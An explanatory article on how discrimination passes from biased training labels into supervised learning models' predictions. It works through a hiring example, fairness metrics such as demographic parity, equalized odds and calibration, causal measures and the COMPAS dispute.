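# How discrimination passes from training data to learned labels and final predictions in machine learning

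## The stages of a learning pipeline

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer program derives a rule from past cases with known answers and applies it to new cases. Lenders use such rules to estimate who will repay a loan, courts to estimate which defendants the police will arrest again, and employers to sort job applications. People or institutions usually supply the known answers, such as a loan officer's approval, a police record or a manager's rating. If they treated one group worse than another, the past cases may reflect that unequal treatment, and the rule may repeat, enlarge, shrink or even reverse it. The result depends on the steps between the old decisions and the new ones.

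### One hiring example

Suppose a firm keeps the files of 200 past applicants for the same kind of job. Each file contains the applicant's features (X), such as schooling, years of experience and a test result. It also contains a label, which is what the firm wants to predict for future applicants. Here the label is an evaluator's judgment of whether the applicant was qualified (1) or not (0).

Training means searching a set of candidate rules for the one whose outputs differ least from the labels in the files. That rule is the model. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) describes training this way and notes the usual assumption that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Most models output a score, which is an estimated probability that the label is 1, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of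 0.52 means yes. The firm runs the model on this year's applicants, whom no evaluator has seen, and interviews those who get a yes.

"Label" can mean four things here. The true label (Y) is whether the applicant could do the job, which the firm may never find out. The recorded label (Y′) is what the evaluator wrote in the file. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) makes the same distinction between the "construct of interest" and the observed label. The learned label (Ŷ) is the one the trained model assigns to a case, old or new, whether the firm acts on it or uses it to train a second model. A final prediction is a learned label that the firm uses to make a decision about a new case.

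An applicant's true qualification, recorded label, learned label and final prediction can differ. Suppose she was qualified (Y = 1) but the evaluator recorded her as unqualified (Y′ = 0). When the firm runs the finished model over the old files, she scores 0.52, because most people with similar files had a recorded label of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, her learned label is therefore 1. A year later she applies again with the same file, but the firm has fewer places and has raised the threshold to 0.6, so the final prediction is 0. This matches the evaluator's label, but its immediate cause is the shortage of places.

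The law restricts unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic (A), such as sex or ethnicity. Here, A divides the 200 applicants into an advantaged group, a, and a disadvantaged group, b.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Truly qualified (Y = 1) | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified but marked down | 0 | 10 |
| Recorded as qualified (Y′ = 1) | 50 | 40 |

The share of a group with the positive label is its base rate, and the gap, or risk difference, is the positive rate in group a minus the positive rate in group b. For the true labels the gap is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. For the recorded labels it is

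P(Y′ = 1 | A = a) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = b) = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, apply the same subtraction to a dataset and to a model's predictions so that the two can be compared. In their example table of ten job applicants, 4 of 5 men and 2 of 5 women got the job, a gap of 0.40. They also describe a realistic hiring case in which an employment bureau counts a match between candidate and job as successful if the company hired the candidate, but companies had systematically favoured white men for senior board positions.

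The firm in the example sees only the bottom row of the table, so it can judge a model only against the evaluators' labels. A model that agrees with the evaluators on all 200 files would score 100% accuracy, although it is wrong about 10 people. A model that recovered all the true labels would score 95%. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process, but they do so because any alternative would require assumptions about which people the process had mislabelled.

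### Where discrimination can enter

Some discrimination enters before anyone reviews an applicant's file. Unequal schooling and closed professional networks affect the features, and they can also affect the true label, since a person who never got good training may actually be less prepared for the job. According to testimony on data mining in hiring before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency for workplace discrimination, much present-day inequality results from "institutional" discrimination as well as the irrational prejudice of individual decision-makers. The hiring example leaves this out by assuming that each group has 50 qualified people.

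Someone also decides who gets a label. If the firm wanted to predict performance on the job, it would have labels only for the people it had hired. Such selective labels are common, and Rambachan and Roth (2019) study them in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. Lenders observe repayment only for people who received loans, and police learn whether a pedestrian was carrying contraband only if they search that person. A manager who holds group b to a higher standard changes which members of group b appear in the data, even if every later performance rating is accurate. In the example, all 200 applicants have a label, so selection doesn't affect the data there either.

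The example does contain an error in the label itself. Label bias is a systematic mismatch between recorded and true labels that differs between groups. In the example, recorded and true labels agree for 100% of group a and 90% of group b. Li and colleagues describe several ways label bias arises. An organisation may record something other than what it wants to know, as when a university wants to identify successful students but records their grades. A measuring instrument may err more often for one group. Human judges may also systematically disfavour a group, as the firm's evaluators do. Li and colleagues add that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because it depends on what the label is supposed to measure.

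Training can produce a gap between groups in a model's predictions even when the recorded labels have none. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two women and two men. One woman and one man have the good outcome, so the gap in the labels is zero. The model may use only a performance measure, which is high for the successful woman and low for everyone else, including the successful man. The natural rule predicts success for anyone with a high measure. It is right about three of the four people, but it gives a positive prediction to half the women and none of the men. The gap can arise without a prejudiced evaluator because the feature identifies successful people in one group and misses them in the other.

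The last stage applies a threshold to the model's scores. In the firm's case, suppose the evaluators' markdowns had nothing to do with the features, so that any qualified member of group b had the same 10 in 50 chance of losing the positive label. Two applicants, one from each group, have features that make each of them 60% likely to be qualified. A model that reproduces the recorded rates and can tell the groups apart scores the applicant from group a at 0.60 and the one from group b at 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48. The firm interviews only the first applicant at a threshold of 0.5, both at 0.45, and neither at 0.65. The same distortion in the scores can therefore deny an applicant an interview or make no difference, depending on a threshold that the firm may have chosen for budget reasons.

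### Disparity and discrimination

The recorded gap of 0.10 is a disparity, which anyone with the files can compute, but calling it discrimination requires a judgment about what caused it. A second firm could have the same records, with 50 positives in group a and 40 in group b, because only 40 people in group b were qualified and its evaluators made no mistakes. The two firms' files could match line by line, and the same algorithm would then derive the same model from both, even though only the first firm's evaluators treated equally qualified people unequally.

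Legal usage is similar. Xiang (2021) explains that discrimination in US law generally means making decisions "because of" a protected characteristic. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, a housing case, the Supreme Court required a causal connection between how decisions were made and the unequal outcomes. Computer scientists often use the term more loosely. Kamiran and Calders, for instance, use "discrimination" for the gap in outcomes itself.

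The looser usage does no harm under some conditions. Zhang and colleagues define discrimination causally, as the average change in the label if everyone's group were switched and the rest of the mechanism stayed the same. They prove that this causal effect equals the plain gap if nothing else in the model causes group membership, if the hidden influences on the variables are independent of one another, and if every effect of group on the label counts as discriminatory. The last condition matters a lot because a causal definition doesn't settle which causes are objectionable. If the second firm's applicants from group b were less often qualified because their schools were worse, its gap of 0.10 would still be discrimination by this definition, although no one at the firm did anything wrong.

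A gap of zero does not rule out discrimination either. In another small dataset from Liu and colleagues, 20% of women and 20% of men have a high income. But in one of the two sectors where these people work, the shares are 31% of women and 9% of men, and in the other they are 5% of women and 29% of men. These two substantial disparities cancel out in the total. Whether either is discriminatory depends on why incomes differ within each sector, and perhaps also on how people came to work in that sector, neither of which the counts can show.

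Discrimination can also exist where every label is correct. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. If family support correlates with ethnicity, the bank can predict defaults more accurately by using ethnicity as a proxy, but doing so is illegal. A finding of discrimination therefore does not by itself show that the labels are wrong.

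### Cleaned data and "bias in, bias out"

Concern about programs that copy biased decisions is older than the research field. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 British Medical Journal article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes a case at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. A member of staff studied how the admissions panel graded applicants and wrote a program to do the first round of selection. The staff member adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results correlated 90–95% with the panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record, and the Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As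 many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race.

A person wrote the rule for the St George's program, so it was not machine learning in the present sense. But the panel's gradings served as recorded labels, and the program was meant to match them closely. According to the article, the program introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias that already existed.

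Data-mining researchers began studying the problem systematically in 2008. That year, in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini studied classification rules that discriminate and showed that deleting the protected characteristic from the data is not enough when other background knowledge can substitute for it. Their 2009 paper, *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, addressed detecting discrimination in classifiers that learn from biased decisions. Kamiran and Calders's *Classifying without discriminating*, also from 2009, proposed repairing the data before training, on the premise that a model trained on data biased against a group will be biased against that group.

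Their 2011 article gives a formula for one such repair, which they call massaging. Massaging changes labels in pairs, turning a 0 into a 1 in the disadvantaged group and a 1 into a 0 in the advantaged group, until the gap is zero. The number of pairs is the gap times the product of the two group sizes, divided by the total number of people. For the hiring firm that is 0.10 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 5 pairs, after which each group has 45 recorded positives. But five qualified people in group a now have a wrong label, and at least five of the ten marked-down people in group b still do. The cleaned data is therefore free of the disparity but has at least 10 wrong labels, compared with 10 before.

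Researchers cleaned the data because they expected that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data would probably make predictions with less discrimination, or none. Kamiran and Calders stated this expectation explicitly and tested it experimentally, always on unmodified test data. Zhang and colleagues called it the fundamental assumption of all such methods and pointed out that it had no theoretical guarantee. They then proved that discrimination can remain in the predictions even after it is completely removed from the training data.

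Meanwhile, the idea that biased data produces biased results had become a slogan. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warned lawyers that flawed data can allow algorithms to inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. A 2016 post on the blog Smerity included the line "Biased data in means biased data out". The legal scholar Sandra Mayson gave the phrase its familiar form in the title of *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), which adapts the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". She credited the title to Maron Deering, who had suggested it in 2016.

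Mayson compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If the data show more frequent arrests among black people, an accurate algorithm will predict arrests more often for black people, whether the difference comes from policing or from offending. On that reading, both hiring firms would pass on their gap of 0.10, even though only one has unfair evaluators. Rambachan and Roth take the phrase "bias in, bias out" more narrowly, as the belief that an algorithm trained on data from biased decision-makers must reflect their bias. They call this folk wisdom and show that it can fail, even to the point of bias reversal, when the decision-maker's bias affects only who gets a label. In their model, it holds when the algorithm predicts the human decision itself, which is close to what the hiring firm does when it trains on its evaluators' verdicts.

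## Measuring discrimination at each stage

The hiring firm can look for discrimination in its old files, its evaluators' verdicts and its model's predictions. Some measures need only a count of the positive labels in each group. Others also need the true labels, which the firm may never learn. If it uses the recorded labels instead, it may reach the wrong conclusion.

### Gaps in the recorded labels

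The firm's gap of 0.10 is a difference between two positive rates. Dividing them instead gives their ratio:

P(Y′ = 1 | A = b) / P(Y′ = 1 | A = a) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

US regulators use this ratio in the EEOC's "four-fifths rule", which flags a position if one group's rate is below 80% of the rate for the most favoured group, as Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains. The firm just passes this test, but it would fail one based on British legislation of 1975 on sex discrimination, which set a threshold of five percentage points for the difference between the rates, according to Zhang, Wu and Wu's *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*.

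Differences and ratios disagree most when the rates are very low or very high. If 12% of group a and 2% of group b get the positive label, the difference is 0.10 but the ratio is 0.17. If the rates are 98% and 88%, the difference is also 0.10 but the ratio is 0.90, which is close to parity, even though members of group b are six times as likely to get the negative label.

Both measures can also mislead by comparing people in different situations. A comparison of all women's pay with all men's, as Liu and colleagues point out, may set chief executives against kitchen hands. They therefore split the data by explanatory attributes (E), which are features such as profession that may account for a difference in outcomes, and compute the gap within each subset:

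gap(e) = P(Y′ = 1 | A = a, E = e) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = b, E = e).

The gap in each subset is the women's rate minus the men's, so a positive number favours women. The overall figure is the average of these gaps, weighted by subset size. In an example of 125 people in two employment sectors, the sectors have opposite disparities that cancel out in the total, and splitting the data by sector reveals them.

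| | Women with high income | Men with high income | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 of 50 (0.20) | 15 of 75 (0.20) | 0 |
| One sector | 9 of 29 (0.31) | 3 of 33 (0.09) | 0.22 |
| Other sector | 1 of 21 (0.05) | 12 of 42 (0.29) | −0.24 |

The sectors have 62 and 63 people, so the weighted average is (62 × 0.22 − 63 × 0.24) / 125, or about −0.01. Averaging hides the disparities that the split exposed, so an auditor has to look at each sector's gap separately.

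Real hiring data show the same cancellation. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers that used the same vendor's screening models. Stanford HAI reports that they found no adverse impact under the four-fifths rule when they pooled all the recommendations. When they analyzed each position separately, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. A tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs can look even-handed when all its recommendations are pooled.

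Splitting by the wrong attribute can mislead too. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) gives the example of an invented university that admits 37% of female applicants and 47% of male applicants. Computer science admits 32% of each sex and electrical engineering admits 52% of each. The overall gap arises because three quarters of the women applied for computer science, compared with a quarter of the men. Splitting applicants by test score instead would suggest discrimination, because women are 10 points behind men among both low and high scorers.

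In a second example, women and men have equal admission rates overall and within each subject. But among computer science applicants, the university admits 30% of women and 36% of men with low scores, and 50% of women and 40% of men with high scores. Zhang and colleagues consider the figures for low scorers clear evidence of discrimination against women. They suggest that the figures for high scorers might reflect tokenism, in which a university rejects some strong male applicants so that it can refute a complaint.

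They choose the attributes with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The attributes must block every route between sex and admission except the direct arrow, and none of them may be a consequence of the decision. Subject alone meets these conditions, as do subject and test score together, but test score alone does not. They also prove that an auditor needs only one split, which compares the sexes within every combination of the decision's other direct causes. If no gap in that split reaches the threshold, no gap in any other valid split will.

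This procedure looks only for direct discrimination. If teachers had steered women away from electrical engineering, a comparison within subjects would leave that out.

### Causal measures

Causal measures divide a gap according to how group membership affects a decision. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, race may affect a lender's decision directly. Race may also affect it through the applicant's zip code, as in redlining, or through income, which they treat as a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

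The total effect of switching everyone's group includes every route by which group affects approval. The direct effect is how much the approval rate for group b would change if the lender treated its members as members of group a but their features stayed the same. An indirect effect is how much that rate would change if the lender still treated them as members of group b, but their features along a chosen route, such as zip code, took values typical of group a.

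Let Q stand for all the direct causes of the decision other than group. Then

direct effect = Σ P(Y′ = 1 | A = a, Q = q) P(Q = q | A = b) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = b),

indirect effect = Σ P(Y′ = 1 | A = b, Q = q) P(Q = q | A = a) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = b),

where each sum runs over the values of Q and the indirect effect covers all the indirect routes together.

Suppose the lender considers only race and neighbourhood, and that 80% of group a but 40% of group b live in the north of the city. In the north the lender approves 70% of applicants from group a and 60% of those from group b. In the south it approves 50% and 30%. The overall approval rates are 0.66 and 0.42, a gap of 0.24. The direct effect is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.16, and the indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.42 = 0.12.

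The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.28, which is more than the total effect. Race makes a bigger difference to approval in the south, so moving people north would also reduce the direct effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total unless the causal relationships are linear. So it can be wrong to say that a certain percentage of a gap is direct discrimination and the rest is not.

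The calculations also assume that the causal graph is right and that the hidden influences on different variables are independent of one another. Suppose the hiring firm's evaluators had also met the applicants, and the files don't record how the applicants came across. If the groups came across differently for reasons unrelated to the evaluators' prejudices, the difference would appear as a direct effect of group membership.

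Even with a correct graph, an auditor cannot compute some indirect effects from records. Suppose race affects family wealth, which affects a loan decision through both zip code and savings. The auditor counts the zip code route as discriminatory but accepts the savings route. To isolate the zip code route, the auditor would need to know what wealth the same person would have had in each racial group, and nobody observes both. Zhang and colleagues derive upper and lower limits on the effect for such cases. If the upper limit is below the legal threshold, the auditor can still rule out indirect discrimination.

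### Errors in the labels

All the measures so far take the recorded labels as they stand. To measure how far the labels themselves are wrong, one needs two error rates for each group g:

false negative rate of the labels = P(Y′ = 0 | Y = 1, A = g),

false positive rate of the labels = P(Y′ = 1 | Y = 0, A = g).

The firm's evaluators labeled 10 of the 50 qualified people in group b as unqualified, so their false negative rate is 0.20 for group b and 0 for group a. Their false positive rate is 0 for both groups. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) uses the same one-sided pattern of errors to model implicit bias, for example in a hiring manager who scores résumés. In its model, each person in the disadvantaged group whose correct label is positive has a fixed probability of being labeled negative, independently of the others.

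Comparing the two kinds of labeling error separately can reveal label bias that a comparison of overall accuracy misses. Li and colleagues' formal definition of label bias compares only the share of correct labels in each group. Suppose the evaluators had passed 10 unqualified people in group a and marked down 10 qualified people in group b. The labels would be correct for 90% of each group, so the formula would show no label bias, even though the share recorded as qualified would be 0.60 in group a and 0.40 in group b.

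But the firm's files do not contain these error rates. If p is a group's true base rate, its recorded rate is

P(Y′ = 1 | A = g) = p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

The firm knows only the left side, which is 0.40 for group b. This firm's markdowns could produce that figure, but so could accurate labels, as at the second firm with the same records. It could also come from 30 qualified people and 10 unqualified people whom the evaluators generously passed. The figure is therefore compatible with bias against group b, no bias, or bias in its favour. Adding features to the files does not settle which is true, because the same three explanations are possible among people with identical features.

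Evidence about label errors has to come from outside the records or from assumptions about how people made those records. Medicine sometimes has outside evidence. Li and colleagues cite a finding that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Researchers could establish this because they had a better measurement of the same patients' oxygen, whereas the firm has no better measurement of its applicants.

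### Correspondence experiments

A correspondence experiment can detect unequal treatment without the true labels. Researchers create two versions of an application that differ only in signs of group membership, such as the name, and compare the responses. Since the qualifications are the same, any systematic difference in the responses must come from those signs. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the design to studies of the labour market, of which the best known is Bertrand and Mullainathan's from 2004. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical applications under different names, and those with names that suggested a Black applicant received significantly fewer callbacks.

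Such an experiment could distinguish the hiring firm from the second firm, which has identical records but whose evaluators made no mistakes. Researchers would take files from a pool in which half the people are qualified and give each firm's evaluators two versions of every file, one for group a and one for group b. The hiring firm's biased evaluators would pass 50% of the group a versions and 40% of the group b versions, while the second firm's accurate evaluators would pass 50% of both.

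The experiment has to use new files because researchers can't rerun verdicts from ten years ago, and it measures only how people respond to the signs researchers change. If group b had worse schooling, both versions of a file would contain the same poor school results, so the difference in schooling would not affect the comparison. A name can also suggest other things, such as age or social class.

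Researchers can run the same test on a model by giving it both versions of every file. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, define the result as the average difference between the model's outputs. In the notation used here,

correspondence measure = average of h(T(X, a)) − h(T(X, b)),

where h is the model and T(X, g) is the version of file X that signals group g. For applications to a master's programme, they had language models change names, pronouns, titles such as "Mr.", family terms such as "daughter", and mentions of single-sex organisations such as fraternities. Each replacement name came from a past applicant from the same country.

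A nonzero result for a model does not prove that its training labels were biased. Isley and colleagues treated the admissions officers' actual scores, which run from 4 to 20, as correct and trained a model on them. The model scored the male versions lower by 0.64 points (±0.56). The difference almost disappeared in models given a broader set of information, including the records of past students. They think the first model lacked some information that mattered for admission and was correlated with sex, and used signs of sex instead. They say missing information could also explain why Amazon's experimental recruiting tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's", which observers usually blame on biased hiring data.

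Still, the correspondence measure can reveal problems that comparisons with recorded labels miss. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from a large experiment on age discrimination in hiring. It found cases where equalising the groups' base rates seemed to produce parity by the usual measures but left a disparity of about 10%.

### Metrics for predictions

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compare several definitions of a non-discriminatory prediction. Demographic parity means equal rates of positive predictions:

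P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates, so that qualified people have the same chance of a yes in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

Equalized odds requires this and also equal false positive rates, so that unqualified people have the same chance of a mistaken yes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

Calibration within groups concerns the score, S, before the firm applies a threshold. Among people of either group who have score s, a share s should have the positive label:

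P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = g) = s for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why a score should correspond to the same probability in each group. If a score of 0.6 meant a 60% chance of the outcome in one group and a 45% chance in the other, anyone using the scores would have a reason to treat people with equal scores differently depending on their group.

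Demographic parity can be measured without labels, but the other three definitions require them, and a firm that lacks the true label Y will usually substitute the recorded label Y′. The table compares the earlier model that agrees with the evaluators on all 200 files with the one that recovers all the true labels. Each cell gives the rate for group a, then for group b.

| | Copies the evaluators | Recovers the true labels |
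|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| True positive rate, by recorded label | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| False positive rate, by recorded label | 0, 0 | 0, 0.17 |
| True positive rate, by true label | 1, 0.80 | 1, 1 |
| False positive rate, by true label | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The model that copies the evaluators satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds when both are measured against the recorded labels. The accurate model violates equalized odds on those labels because it correctly predicts yes for the 10 marked-down people, and those predictions count as false positives among the 60 recorded negatives in group b. If the true labels are used instead, the accurate model satisfies both criteria and the copy violates equal opportunity.

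Calibration follows the same pattern if a yes is a score of 1 and a no is a score of 0. The copy is calibrated against the recorded labels, but the accurate model is not, because only 40 of the 50 people in group b whom it scores 1 have a recorded positive. The accurate model is calibrated against the true labels, but the copy is not, because 10 of the 60 people in group b whom it scores 0 are qualified.

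This weakens one of Hardt and colleagues' arguments for their definitions. They object to demographic parity partly because it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' base rates differ. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor, which they say "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". Their argument is persuasive if the label records whether someone repaid a loan. But if the label is an evaluator's verdict, equalized odds also permits a predictor that exactly reproduces the evaluator's prejudice.

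Their other objection to demographic parity applies whatever the label is. A firm could choose the 45 best applicants from group a and 45 at random from group b, and the selection rates would be equal. Demographic parity would detect the copied bias in this example only because the groups happen to be equally qualified.

### Why the metrics conflict

A dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use for criminal defendants, drew attention to conflicts between these definitions. The positive label here is unfavourable, since it means that a defendant reoffends. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova,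 2017) showed that both findings could be right and that the first largely followed from the second.

Northpointe based its defence on positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct. Equal PPV in both groups is called predictive parity. Predictive parity resembles calibration, but a calibrated score can still violate it at a given threshold. If most people above the threshold have a score of 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, a positive prediction is less likely to be correct in the second group.

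To see why PPV restricts the error rates, take a group of N people with base rate p. The group has pN positives, and the model correctly identifies TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each correct positive prediction there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the group's (1 − p)N negatives gives the false positive rate:

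FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives. Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.8. At a base rate of 0.5, the FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. At 0.4, it is 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.13. The hiring firm's recorded base rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so no model with a PPV and TPR of 0.8 in both groups could also have equal FPRs.

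In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and TPR, the formula would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Chouldechova calculates that equalising the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would require COMPAS to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. She prefers, at least in some cases, to give up equal PPV, for example by using different thresholds for the two groups. Even a small difference in PPV makes a wide range of error rates possible.

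Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores without a threshold. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for positives, and equal average scores across groups for negatives. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p. If positives average x and negatives average y in both groups, then px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). Groups with different base rates must then have different values of y, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximate equality requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

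When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity is compatible with equalized odds only if selection is in effect random, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes. A calibrated score cannot satisfy demographic parity in this case, because each group's average score must equal that group's base rate. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) derive these conflicts together in *The Pokémon Theorem* and note that researchers on educational and employment tests had found similar ones by the 1970s.

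They also prove that a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another whenever the groups' features differ, even if the base rates are equal. This result depends on a very broad definition of a criterion, which allows comparing the groups' averages of almost any function of the features, and some of those differences would matter to nobody. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness, but it doesn't show that every model treats someone unfairly.

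### How biased labels create a conflict

The impossibility results apply to whichever label the auditor uses. In the hiring example, both groups have a true base rate of 0.5, so the definitions need not conflict. Suppose a model selects 40 of the 50 qualified people and 10 of the 50 unqualified people in each group. Suppose too that the evaluators' markdowns were unrelated to the features, so the model selects 8 of the 10 marked-down people, the same proportion as among other qualified people.

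| | Group a, either label | Group b, true label | Group b, recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Measured against the true labels, the model satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It is also calibrated if each yes is scored 0.8 and each no 0.2. Measured against the recorded labels, it violates equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. The 8 marked-down people it accepts count as errors, which brings the false positives in group b to 18 of 60 recorded negatives. An auditor with only the files would conclude that the model is too lenient towards group b.

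Correcting this apparent leniency would harm group b. The evaluators marked down one in five qualified people in that group, so its recorded PPV could reach 0.8 only if everyone the model accepted were qualified. In group a, one in five of those accepted could be unqualified. The firm would achieve predictive parity in the recorded labels by holding group b to a higher standard. If it also kept the true positive rate at 0.8, the recorded false positive rates would be the 0.20 and 0.13 from the formula, although the groups are equally qualified.

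The same doubt applies to the COMPAS data, which record new arrests rather than new offences. Chouldechova cites federal statistics for 2015 showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants counted as non-reoffenders probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the gap between the recorded base rates of 51% and 39% could be larger or smaller than the true gap, and the error rates in the dispute could also be wrong in either direction.

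## From the gap in labels to the gap in predictions

The gap in a model's predictions can differ from the gap in its training labels only if the model disagrees with some of those labels. Each disagreement counts as an error here, even if the evaluator was wrong and the model is right. The size of the gap in predictions depends on how these errors are distributed between the two groups.

### How errors change the gap

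Suppose the hiring firm trains a model on its 200 files and then runs it on the same files. In group a, the model predicts yes for 5 people whom the evaluators recorded as unqualified, and no for 5 whom they recorded as qualified. In group b, it makes 2 errors of the first kind and 10 of the second.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| False positives | 5 | 2 |
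| False negatives | 5 | 10 |
| Positive predictions | 50 | 32 |

To get from recorded positives to positive predictions, one adds the false positives and takes away the false negatives. Dividing by the size of the group gives

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = g) = P(Y′ = 1 | A = g) + FP(g) − FN(g),

where FP(g) and FN(g) are the false positives and false negatives as shares of everyone in group g. Subtracting the equation for group b from the one for group a gives an identity that Zhang and colleagues prove:

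prediction gap = label gap + [FP(a) − FN(a)] − [FP(b) − FN(b)].

They call the part after the label gap the error bias. For the firm,

0.10 + (0.05 − 0.05) − (0.02 − 0.10) = 0.18.

The model makes almost as many errors in group a (10) as in group b (12), but the errors in group a cancel out, while most of those in group b go against the applicant.

In the identity, false positives and false negatives must each be divided by the size of the whole group. The usual error rates instead divide false positives by the recorded negatives and false negatives by the recorded positives, which gives 2/60 and 10/40 for group b. Using those rates in the identity would give an incorrect gap of about 0.32.

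The derivation does not depend on how the firm trained the model or on whether the labels are right. Once the firm has the predictions, it can measure the gap by counting the yeses in each group, but the identity also shows where a change in the gap came from and limits how large the change can be.

### Fair labels and unfair predictions

A model with no errors reproduces the label gap exactly. So does a model with many errors if its false positives and false negatives cancel out within each group. With 15 of each per group, the firm's model would be wrong about 30% of people and still have a gap of 0.10. Measured against the evaluators' records, the model that recovers all the true labels makes 10 errors, all false positives in group b, so its gap is 0.10 + 0 − 0.10 = 0.

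Predictions can also have a large gap when the labels have none, as in Liu and colleagues' four-person dataset, where the model uses only the performance measure.

| | Good outcome | High measure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | yes | yes | yes |
| Second woman | no | no | no |
| First man | yes | no | no |
| Second man | no | no | no |

The model's only error is a false negative for one of the two men. With women as group a, the identity gives 0 + (0 − 0) − (0 − 0.5) = 0.5.

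Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) write in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* that a model cannot be biased against a group if its training data are unbiased. The four-person dataset is a counterexample when bias is measured by the gap used here, which is one of their two measures.

### Are the two gaps independent?

Liu and colleagues err in the opposite direction by claiming that if a model makes any errors, the discrimination in its predictions is independent of the discrimination in its training data. In their proof, they consider a model that is right about everyone in the protected group and wrong about everyone else, and assert that its gap is 1 whatever the labels are. The gap is actually the sum of the two groups' recorded rates minus 1, so it depends on the labels.

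They may have been thinking of a model that predicts yes for everyone in one group and no for everyone in the other, which has a gap of 1 whatever the labels are. But in the firm's files that model would be wrong about 50% of group a and 40% of group b, so it shows only that a model with enough errors can have a gap of any size.

The identity gives a limit. A group's false positives minus its false negatives cannot exceed, in either direction, its total error rate e(g) = FP(g) + FN(g). Therefore

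|prediction gap − label gap| ≤ e(a) + e(b).

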